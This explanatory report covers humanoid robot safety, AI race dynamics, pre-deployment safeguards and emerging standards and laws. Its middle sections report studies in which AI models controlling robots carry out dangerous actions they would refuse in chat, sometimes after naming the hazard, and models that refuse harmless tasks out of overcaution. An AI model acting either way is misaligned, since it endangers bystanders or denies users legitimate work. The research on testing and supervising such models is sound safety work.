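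The trade-off between speed and safety is also less strict for robots than most of the models assume. A robot that misjudges its grip and breaks dishes is both less safe and less useful, so fixing the problem helps the company sell the robot. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that safety work can speed up development, and assume only that it does so less than other spending would. Their assumption probably holds for an emergency stop or a month of fall tests, which don't help a robot fold shirts.

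Robot start-ups are a less reassuring case. For one that depends on its next funding round, a small delay can be as decisive as it is in the most dangerous models of competition. Such a company would also have little money to pay damages.

Every company that tests robots near people can cause an accident, whether or not it wins the market. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each competitor then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the others. Something similar could happen with humanoids if one bad accident made buyers distrust all of them. Semantic errors may be harder to trace than a broken wrist. For example, a household robot could give somebody the wrong medicine without anyone noticing for a week. A faulty software update could also reach thousands of robots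 in one night, before anyone had learned from the first injury.

AGI fits the pessimistic models much better. The first company to build it might gain a permanent advantage over its competitors. The worst accidents could harm everyone and be impossible to undo, so there might be no court able to make the company pay and no second chance to apply the lessons. Askell and colleagues think that if AI progress comes in sudden leaps, checks before release are likely to work better than lawsuits and lost sales afterwards.

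Even for AGI, the 2013 model is a simplification. It has one finish line and lets each team choose its safety level once, whereas labs release new AI models repeatedly and can revise that choice. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. That would give labs more chances to respond to each other, but the competitive pressure would never end.

A company such as Google DeepMind, which develops robot models as part of its work towards AGI, faces both sets of incentives. Liability for injuries might make it careful about how a robot moves around people, but do little to slow its development of the general model that the robot runs on.

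Competition between governments resembles the drug industry even less, because no court can easily make a major power pay for harm it causes abroad. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, describes a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain could sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

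### Does talk of a race help create one?

In all these models, competitors act on what they believe about each other, and those beliefs can be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how this happened with long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up competing. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

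Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do similar damage in AI. The paper considers the risks of both such talk and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) goes further, arguing that the perception of a race could push every country to deploy unsafe AI and is a greater danger than falling behind. Talk of a race can also be used to argue against regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Chatham House (2023), a British foreign policy institute, warned that states in a hurry might sidestep ethical principles entirely.

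One objection is that the competition is real, whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accept that the rhetoric reflects changes in strategy, such as China's national goals and companies' competition for researchers. Robot makers would still need their next funding round if everyone stopped saying "race". A model of competition between countries by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster AGI development.

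*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps show when each side is right. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm's AI becomes more advanced than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can see what the other is doing and respond.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. In one of the paper's examples, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 on its scale of effective hazard, given the firms' profits and the speed of safety research. Below 0.5, two evenly matched firms can't sustain restraint, because each would earn more by racing whatever the other did, so changing how people talk would achieve little. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm could gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

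Between the thresholds, either racing or restraint can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each get a payoff of 0.40 if both hold back, compared with about 0.34 if they race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced from the start. In this range, claims that a race is unavoidable could cause one by convincing each firm that the other will never slow down.

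Promises of restraint would not be enough to reverse this, because a firm could still race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, since a firm that cheats has longer to build a lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, by contrast, information makes races more dangerous, but teams choose their precautions only once. When firms can keep responding to each other, seeing a rival's progress also lets them see when it has slowed down.

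## Which safety measures must come before deployment, and which can wait?

A robot maker that could lose a funding round or a factory contract by waiting is unlikely to finish every precaution before its first sale. Whether a precaution can wait depends on how hard it is to add to robots already sold, and on how badly someone could get hurt in the meantime. A company can rewrite a rule about serving peanuts and send it to every customer overnight, but it can't make the robots they already have 20 kilograms lighter.

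### Weight, force and speed

Developers settle a robot's size and weight early, and these are among the hardest things to change later. Current humanoids average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). All but two makers cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

A 66-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second, a slow walk, has 33 joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times the square of its speed). Halving the speed cuts that by three quarters, so a speed limit is an effective precaution, and a developer can easily relax it later. But it does little about falls. If the robot's centre of mass is 80 centimetres above the floor, toppling over from a standstill releases about 520 joules, nearly 16 times its kinetic energy at a slow walk, and only making the robot lighter or lower would reduce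 that.

Developers also limit how hard a robot can press. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a ceiling of 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram object, a limit adapted from guidance on contact between people and industrial robots. It tested 24 robot models in simulation against this and several other rules. Fifteen models succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs.

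The figures show that a success rate is a poor guide to safety. The model GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but also broke the rules more often. The figures don't mean that one run in five would hurt someone, because the scenes contained no people and some of the rules are strict. For example, pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation.

It is safer to enforce physical limits, such as speed limits and workspace boundaries, outside the AI model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that writes programs for machines, finds that these limits are easier to specify and enforce than the intent behind a new instruction. In 110 simulated drone flights designed to cross a forbidden boundary, the AI model declined 48 of the commands, and a separate server blocked the other 62.

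Strict limits on force rule out some work. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed, which takes enough force to injure them. A developer has to decide before choosing the motors whether its robot will ever do such work.

### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

An ordinary robot arm bolted to the floor is easy to stop. The controller cuts the power, the brakes lock and the arm stays where it is. Most two-legged robots, however, need continuous powered control to balance. Prather and Keller warn that such a robot may topple even with every joint locked, so pressing its emergency stop could cause an accident.

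A humanoid robot could kneel or sit down before switching off, but this takes power, working sensors and a little time. The movement could also hit someone. Under most safety standards, a stop should create no new hazards, but Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may have to recoil or swing part of its body to avoid falling.

A wheeled base wide enough to stay upright without power avoids most of the risk that a robot will fall when its power is cut, though the robot can't then climb stairs. A developer that chooses legs and later finds it can't make them stop safely may have to redesign the whole machine, so postponing work on safe stopping could be expensive.

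It is also hard to prove that a stop works. For a simple emergency-stop circuit, engineers can estimate the number of dangerous failures per hour from the known failure rates of its parts. A humanoid can fall with every part working, because the floor is wet or somebody bumps into it. Prather and Keller therefore think success rates for particular behaviours would be a better measure of balance than failures per hour. In September 2025 they found no standard test for a robot's ability to recover its balance, and concluded that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before working around the public.

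### Keeping people away, or noticing them

Until a developer can show that its robot stops safely, it can use a fence to keep people out of the robot's reach. A fence is cheap and works with any software. For a humanoid, the fenced area has to allow for a fall as well as braking. A robot of average height that falls with an arm stretched out could hit someone about two metres away.

A robot working in a kitchen can't be fenced off from people, so it has to detect them. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's planning model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's human-detection feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users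 not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare. A developer putting a heavy robot near people therefore also needs a separate, safety-rated sensor.

Other recent results support that caution. In *Tripwire* (2026), a simulated robot touched a person in 86 of 168 scenes. The number fell to 66 when an AI agent supervised the robot, and to 32 when the agent could also write its own interrupts, which stop the robot if a particular condition arises. That is a big improvement, but the robot still touched a person in almost one scene in five. A developer can improve this kind of detection while its robots work behind a fence, where a missed detection hurts nobody.

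### Can the model tell what is dangerous?

Even a light, slow robot can put a knife in a toy box. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests for this kind of error, using scenes based on photographs and hospital injury reports. In the first version, Sermanet and colleagues asked models whether an instruction was undesirable in a given scene. They also gave the models a "constitution", a list of rules to check the instruction against.

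Automatically revising one constitution's rules raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. People can read these rules and adapt them to a hospital or a home, so they can keep improving them after a robot goes on sale. But even the best constitution reached only 84.3% agreement, although some of the questions were about preference more than safety.

On the second version, models were better at recognising a danger than at knowing what to do about it. Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025, which identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. The best model scored only 74% when judging whether an action would make things better or worse. Models have improved since. The newest version tests how they behave when they control a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it checks whether they refuse tasks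 that break the robot's limits, stop when hardware fails or people come too close, screen out tasks the robot can't do, and ask for help when a situation is unclear.

Researchers outside the company have found that current models often carry out dangerous requests through a robot that they would refuse in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five unsafe jobs, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of them then controlled a real robot's gripper and refused in 18% of 612 trials. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner request, it never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, although the same models bring up these dangers when asked in text.

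*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reports more mixed results. Alt gave models harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes, such as moving a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Across six models, the share of runs with a dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. Only the three models with downloadable weights got worse, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. OpenAI's two models never exceeded 10%. In 55% of the unsafe runs with step-by-step control, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so failing to notice hazards doesn't explain all the dangerous actions.

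GPT-6 Astra took part in both studies and did much better in Alt's. One reason may be that Alt's robot could speak to its operator, which gave the model an easy way to object. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) offers some support for this. Astra did not refuse in any of its 15 dangerous household trials, and it completed the harm in four. Its only way to decline was a command for giving up on goals it couldn't achieve. When Grover instead asked it beforehand, with the same camera images, whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 dangerous ones and accepted all 15 harmless ones.

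Asking that question takes very little time, so a developer has no good reason to postpone it. One check at the start isn't enough, though, because some hazards appear only once the robot is at work. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system that checks the task and each proposed action, then checks again just before the robot releases or pours something. Li and colleagues report that, in simulation, these checks cut the share of runs in which Astra caused harm from 11.23% to zero, and the share for the weaker GPT-6 Luna from 61.23% to 12.68%. Both models also completed more tasks safely, so the checks didn't work simply by making the robot do less.

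A robot can also be too cautious. Alt found signs of this in the safest models, which sometimes refused harmless versions of the tasks. Developers can correct this gradually with a supervised fleet, since a needless refusal mostly wastes time.

### Incident reports and software updates

A company needs to set up a way to learn from accidents before the first one happens. If a robot doesn't record its camera images, commands and software version, nobody can recover them afterwards. The company also needs to count hours of use, because five injuries in 10,000 hours are far more worrying than five in 10 million. Good injury records can also help researchers write safety tests. Jindal and colleagues based many of the questions in the ASIMOV benchmark on descriptions from a US system in which about 100 hospitals report roughly 500,000 injuries a year.

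Robots are not yet good at noticing their own failures. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 AI systems that judged whether a robot had done its job. The best system scored 0.77, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Customers and staff therefore need an easy way to report accidents and near misses.

The company must also be able to fix the software on robots it has already sold, and to restore the old version if a new one is worse. It can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few robots first. Updates must also be secure. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) found that fewer studies deal with cybersecurity than with physical safety, although researchers have already found security weaknesses in commercial robots.

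### How many hours would it take to show that a robot is safe?

All these measures need testing, but short tests can't rule out rare accidents. Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs with *LEASH*'s checks, but the true rate could still be about one harmful run in 92.

The same reasoning applies to hours of work. Suppose a robot has serious failures, such as ones that put someone in hospital, at an average rate of λ per hour. If the rate is constant, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

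P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that a robot's true failure rate is below λ, a developer needs a failure-free test long enough that a robot failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of passing. The chance of no failures in a test of length T is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/λ, about 3/λ.

A developer needs about 300,000 hours of operation without a serious failure to show that such failures happen less than once per 100,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day would take 150 days to reach that total, and ten robots would take more than four years. If one serious failure occurred, the total needed would rise to about 474,000 hours, or 237 days for the larger fleet.

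One failure per 100,000 hours is not an especially strict target. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that manufacturers will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026. If all of them worked 20 hours a day and failed at that rate, they would have about 16 serious failures every day.

Yet the target is far beyond the 99% reliable robot in Rachman and colleagues' example, which makes 100 errors a day. In 100,000 hours, or 5,000 working days, that robot would make 500,000 errors, and at most one could be serious if it were to meet the target. A robot that folds socks might achieve that, but one that carries hot coffee probably wouldn't.

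The hours also have to come from conditions similar to those where the robot will be used. A robot that has worked safely for 300,000 hours among trained adults in a warehouse may still be dangerous in a flat with a toddler. Simulation is much cheaper but gives weaker evidence. Li and colleagues describe a study in which eight of ten tasks that a program solved in simulated copies of real scenes also worked on the real robot. This can help a developer choose between programs, but it can't establish a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours.

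### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation assumes that the robot stays the same throughout the test. A new AI model may behave differently, so strictly speaking, the developer has to start counting again.

In 40 of the simulated scenes in *Tripwire*, the robot touched the person 9 times when GPT-6.1 Sol supervised it and 17 times when Claude Opus 5.5 did. The two models succeeded at the task about equally often, in 15 and 13 scenes respectively, so a developer that looked only at success rates would have missed the difference in contact.

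If a company with 100 robots updates its model every 30 days, it collects 60,000 hours of evidence on each version, enough to show that serious failures happen less than once per 20,000 hours. It would need 500 robots to reach the stricter target before every update. Perlo and colleagues note that continuous learning challenges existing safety tests, and a robot that learns continuously has no fixed version to test.

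A developer can keep some of its safety evidence after an update by separating the parts that change often from the parts that don't. If a separate controller enforces the force limit, and the update doesn't change that controller, earlier tests of it still count. But those tests don't show how safe the whole robot is. If the controller misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and the new model attempts ten times as many, ten times as many will get through. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a safeguard had to step in.

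### The case for learning from use

Iterative deployment means releasing systems in stages and learning about their risks from use. The best argument for it is that a handful of robots can't show that serious failures are very rare. Laboratories also can't reproduce every carpet, pet and staircase a robot will encounter. Nor would a short trial reveal how people's behaviour changes over time. Someone who watches a new robot closely may leave it alone with a child after six months without an accident. Prather and Keller warn that a lifelike robot encourages people to trust it too much.

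OpenAI has made iterative deployment a general policy for AI. In its April 2026 principles, Altman writes that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and work out how to use it, which takes time. He traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing, a worry he now calls misplaced. He also says that iterative deployment isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company should favor caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in.

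A robot maker could follow that advice by starting with ten supervised robots. If they ran 20 hours a day for 15 days without a serious failure, the company would have 3,000 hours of evidence that such failures happen less than once per 1,000 hours. It could then run 100 robots for 15 days, and 1,000 for another 15. The last group would add 300,000 hours, and the whole process would take 45 days if nothing went wrong and the software stayed the same.

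Starting with 1,000 robots would save 30 days because a larger fleet produces evidence faster, but it would also do more harm before anyone could react. If the true rate were one serious failure per 1,000 hours, 1,000 robots would have about 20 on the first day, whereas ten robots would have about one every five days.

### When learning from use is a bad idea

Even the slow version allows some serious failures so that people can learn from them. That may be reasonable if the worst likely result is a broken dishwasher, but not if it is a crushed child. Jindal and colleagues reject waiting for accident reports to base safety tests on, because the reports would be scarce and come at a "huge human cost". The people who get hurt may also be visitors or passers-by who never agreed to take part.

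Learning from deployment also helps only if the company can act on what it learns. If it finds out from the first thousand homes that its robot is too heavy, it has to recall every one, and a start-up may not have the money. It may also have gone out of business by then, leaving nobody to send software updates.

GPT-2 is a weak precedent because OpenAI's mistake was being too cautious, which did little harm, whereas a robot maker that was too confident would learn of its mistake when someone was injured. The objection is stronger for AGI, where there might be no chance to correct a mistake. Altman partly agrees, and expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

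A company in a hurry could call almost any early release "iterative deployment". The term means more if the company decides beforehand which failures would stop it from adding robots, and keeps to that decision. The company also needs the basic physical safeguards from the start, because they make the failures it will learn from less severe.

The table sorts the measures on that basis. "Supervised" means that a trained person is watching and can step in.

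| Measure | When it is needed | What happens if it comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable weight, and a base or legs that can stop safely | Before any contact with people | The company has to redesign or recall its robots |
| Force and speed limits outside the AI model | Before any contact with people | One bad decision by the model can injure someone |
| A fence or a safety-rated sensor | Before any contact with people | Safety depends on a model that sometimes misses people |
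| A safety check before the robot acts, and a way for it to refuse | Before any contact with people | The robot may carry out an instruction that its model would reject if asked |
| Recording, incident reports and reversible updates | Before any contact with people | The company learns little from the first accidents and can't fix their causes quickly |
| Better detection of people by the AI model | As a fenced or supervised fleet grows | The robots need fences or close supervision for longer |
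| Better written rules and fewer needless refusals | As a fenced or supervised fleet grows | The robots misjudge unusual situations and refuse some useful work |
| Higher speeds, new tasks and less supervision | As a fenced or supervised fleet grows | The robots earn less for a while |
| Measured rates of very rare failures | Only wide use can supply them | The company can't honestly claim that such failures are very rare |
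| Knowledge of how people behave once they trust robots | Only wide use can supply it | Instructions and safeguards rest on guesses |

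## Are standards and laws arriving before the robots?

General safety law already applies to robots in Europe and the United States, but the first international standard for robots that need power to stay upright isn't due until 2028. Standards usually apply to new products, so robots sold before then may never meet it. The rules also differ between factories, public places and homes.

### Standards that depend on the building

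Ordinary industrial robots have the most settled rules. The main standard, ISO 10218 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), explains how to design these machines safely. Its latest revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report. The standard doesn't apply to household products, service robots that the public can approach, or robots that lift people.

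According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a proposal for a new standard, no existing standard fully covers self-balancing robots. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, and the one for service robots excludes factories. Companies were already using self-balancing robots at their facilities.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for robots with actively controlled stability, which could fall over if they lost power. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, according to Carole Franklin, who runs standards development at the American trade association A3. She considers that timetable fast (ZDNet Korea, *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard.

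By June 2026 they had produced a committee draft. The committee still has to agree on the text. ISO's national members then vote on a draft and later on a final draft. Each vote needs approval from at least 75% of the members voting, according to an ISO bulletin (2026).

ISO limits the new standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which rules out homes and most shops, hotels and streets. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control. A fully teleoperated humanoid in a warehouse would therefore not be covered, even though the danger of it falling on someone is the same. A second part, due later, will cover fitting these robots into particular workplaces.

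Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, whose current edition (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the revision to November 2021, before the first vision-language-action models. ISO registered a final draft in July 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/FDIS 13482* (2025), but was still approving it in June 2026.

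The new edition will cover personal and commercial service robots, including physical contact with people. It may not address falls adequately, since a study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without power. Another draft standard, IEC 63682, covers the hazards of indoor household robots. VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) gives 15 July 2026 as the deadline for comments.

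Sorting robots by location works well for an arm bolted to a factory floor, but Franklin notes that humanoids sit on the boundary between industrial and service robots. A humanoid that unloaded a lorry in a closed stockroom and then filled shelves in front of customers would move from one standard to another.

### Europe's rules for 2027 and 2028

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026). It updates legislation from 2006 and covers hazards ranging from unsafe materials to faulty emergency stops. According to Perlo and colleagues, it also forbids machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to act beyond their "defined task and movement space".

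An inspector can easily check that limit on a welding arm. A robot that does whatever its owner asks has no obvious defined task, and its movement space might be a whole house. Its maker will need a definition broad enough for the robot to be useful but narrow enough to test.

The EU AI Act was going to add requirements for high-risk AI in machines. But in July 2026 the EU moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act doesn't directly apply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They include risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

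The change spares manufacturers from assessing the same machine under two laws, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Perlo and colleagues had complained in 2025 that the overlap created "confusing and tangled requirements". But the change also leaves about 18 months in which companies can sell machines under the new Machinery Regulation before its AI requirements take effect.

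Those requirements won't cover every AI model in a robot. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only adds convenience or efficiency. For the requirements to apply, the machine must also be of a kind that needs an independent safety assessment. A model that moves a 66-kilogram humanoid around a kitchen would probably count as a safety component, while a program that only plans the shopping list would not.

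### China writes new rules while the US relies on old ones

China is writing more rules specifically for humanoids. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* describes a system of standards, published in February 2026, that more than 120 institutions helped develop. Its six parts range from components to safety and ethics. The system is mostly a plan for which standards to write. In August, the industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 important ones by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

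Some of the planned standards are for specific jobs. *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026) describes one for electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points.

On 2 December the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards, including ones on the mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics of humanoids. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the ethics standard would require a humanoid to identify itself as a robot whenever it was on, and to get a user's explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact. Makers would have to limit emotional companionship and let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

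The ministry is still asking for comments on whether to start writing these standards. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting would take 18 months, so the texts would be ready around the middle of 2028. Three large makers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to write the ethics standard. They bring practical expertise, but they also get a say in the rules for their competitors.

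The United States relies mainly on general law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and some states enforce their own workplace rules. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, companies must report dangerous defects promptly and a federal commission can order recalls, but most consumer products need no approval before sale. In most states, a person injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless.

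None of this specifies how a humanoid maker should build a safe stop. American industry groups write voluntary standards for such details. In September 2026, A3 completed a series of standards on industrial mobile robots with a part on the duties of the companies that use them, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

### How a voluntary standard gains force

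An ISO standard doesn't become legally binding when ISO publishes it. In the EU, though, the Commission can cite a European version of the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Regulators then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can still choose another design but has to show that it is safe. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) links the European version of ISO 25785-1 to the Machinery Regulation, but the standard can't create this presumption until it is finished and cited.

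In China, a voluntary national standard becomes binding in practice when a government rule refers to it, as IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) explains. In November, the industry ministry proposed such a rule for robot identity codes. By May, more than 100 companies had already given codes to over 28,000 humanoids under an earlier scheme.

Customers can have the same effect. Franklin says companies have little choice once a customer or regulator asks for certification. A car plant can make certification a condition of buying robots, and the plant's insurer can charge more for uncertified machines. After an accident, an injured worker's lawyer can ask why the maker ignored a precaution the rest of the industry had accepted.

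Buyers, insurers and courts can all refer to a published standard. Until 2028, a factory that wants legged robots can only use a draft that may change or write its own safety requirements. A large carmaker has engineers who can write them, but a small warehouse probably doesn't.

### Is governance lag the biggest risk?

Liu, who directs embodied AI work at an institute in Shenzhen, thinks slow public responses are a more fundamental problem than the loss of jobs to robots. Liu defines governance lag as the delay between a measurable change in how robots are deployed and a public response able to deal with its effects. The lag can make injuries, job losses or a growing monopoly worse, because a government that is slow to notice these harms will have trouble limiting them.

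The argument draws on two older ideas. The legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote in 2011 about the pacing problem, the growing gap between rapid technological change and slower changes in law. The Collingridge dilemma, from a 1980 book by David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear. In 2026 a government could still limit the weight of household humanoids, but it has few injury records on which to base the limit. By 2035 it may have those records, but a limit would be harder to impose if millions of heavy robots were already in use.

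Liu divides governance lag into three delays. Observational lag is the time before the effects of deployment become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a confirmed warning sign to a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty or a formal review. Consultations don't count as a substantive response, so China's proposals this month would not end this lag. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches workers or regions that have lost out.

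Suppose a warehouse has 100 employees who each spend two hours of an eight-hour day moving goods. Robots take over some of this work, cutting the time employees spend on it from 200 hours a day to 170. That is a 15% fall in one kind of work, but total hours drop by less than 4%, and perhaps nobody loses a job. Employment statistics would barely change. Liu therefore wants large users of robots to report which tasks the machines do and how workers' hours change.

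Under one of Liu's suggested triggers, officials would review a workplace if robot operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. This warehouse would qualify for review if its robots' hours had grown enough. Liu presents the numbers as illustrations and hasn't tested them. Other proposals would give each company in the supply chain duties that match what it controls, and set up funds that support displaced workers automatically.

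Liu's case is strongest on jobs, because no agency regularly counts changes in tasks. It is weaker on injuries, since an injured person can complain, go to hospital or sue without waiting for a new reporting system. The claim that lag is the biggest risk is also hard to test, because the response to almost any harm looks late in hindsight. Liu acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about the deployment of general-purpose robots, and that the need to physically install them may slow their spread.

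### Does existing law already cover enough?

In 2025, Perlo and colleagues described an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI. Liu sees fragmentation rather than a vacuum, with separate laws on machines, work, competition and social protection. Perlo and colleagues' own survey of American, British and EU policy partly supports Liu. They identified several gaps, but also found that existing rules address many physical and privacy risks.

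One problem is certification. A regulator knows where to test a car because it mostly stays on roads, but a general-purpose robot might enter a school, a shop and a bedroom. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate such a machine, and in many cases it isn't clear which agency should be in charge. They also found few good tests of what these robots can do and no law that requires developers to use those tests.

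The rules for monitoring robots after sale also have gaps. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, though a company that keeps everything for a year would satisfy both. Their stronger objection is that the regulation requires that it always be possible to correct a machine, but doesn't make clear whether that means taking over its movements or sending it a new model, or who should be watching. Policies on lost jobs and on people's attachment to robots barely exist.

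Existing laws can apply to humanoid robots without naming them. If a robot drops a box on a worker, the employer's duty to provide a safe workplace applies as it would with a forklift, and the manufacturer may be liable if the robot was defective. In 2024, the EU also adopted a directive that gave member states until 9 December 2026 to make companies liable for defective software, including AI.

Liability is harder to assign when several companies control one robot. Perlo and colleagues point to German law on highly automated cars, which can hold a vehicle's "keeper" responsible for injuries even if the manufacturer or a software update caused them. They worry that this uncertainty could also deter useful products. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer, because it makes a company named in advance legally responsible while a car drives itself. With a similar rule for household robots,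 an injured visitor would know whom to sue.

There is also a good argument against writing detailed rules early. A regulator who had only worked with bolted-down arms might require every emergency stop to cut the power at once, which would topple many two-legged robots. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that the group writing ISO 25785-1 wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Novanta has an interest in flexible rules because it supplies technology and helps write the standard, but the emergency stop example supports this approach.

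Standards that specify outcomes are harder to check than those that specify designs. An inspector can see whether a stop button cuts the power, but checking that a robot will come to rest without hurting anyone requires a test that engineers agree on. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which helps correct mistakes but is slow for robots whose software may change every month.

The argument against early rules applies much less to records and reporting. Requiring every robot to have an identity code, a log of its commands and a way to report injuries would leave makers free to choose wheels or legs. It would also produce the evidence regulators need to write better design rules later, which partly answers Collingridge's dilemma. Governments could reasonably introduce these duties now and, except where the danger is already clear, wait for more evidence before setting detailed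 limits on design.

### Factories, public places and homes

The table gives the dates that matter most for general-purpose robots.

| Date or latest status | Rule | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Voluntary |
| Final draft in June 2026 | Revised ISO 13482 | Service robots, including in homes | Voluntary |
| Draft in mid-2026 | IEC 63682 | Robots used indoors at home | Voluntary |
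| 20 January 2027 | EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Binding |
| About May 2028 | ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces that restrict the public | Voluntary |
| About mid-2028 | China's proposed standards | Mechanical and electrical safety, ethics and other matters | Binding if adopted |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements in the EU Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machinery | Binding |

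If shipments grew steadily in line with Bank of America's forecasts, makers would ship about 400,000 humanoids between the start of 2026 and mid-2028, all designed before the main new rules were final.

In factories, the rules will probably arrive at about the same time as large-scale use, because carmakers are still running small pilots. Much of the existing guidance applies to robots on stable wheeled bases. If large orders for legged robots begin in 2027, as one of Apptronik's investors expects, factories could be using them for a year or so before ISO 25785-1 is ready. Until then, factories can use fences to keep people away from the robots, and employers already have a legal duty to protect their staff.

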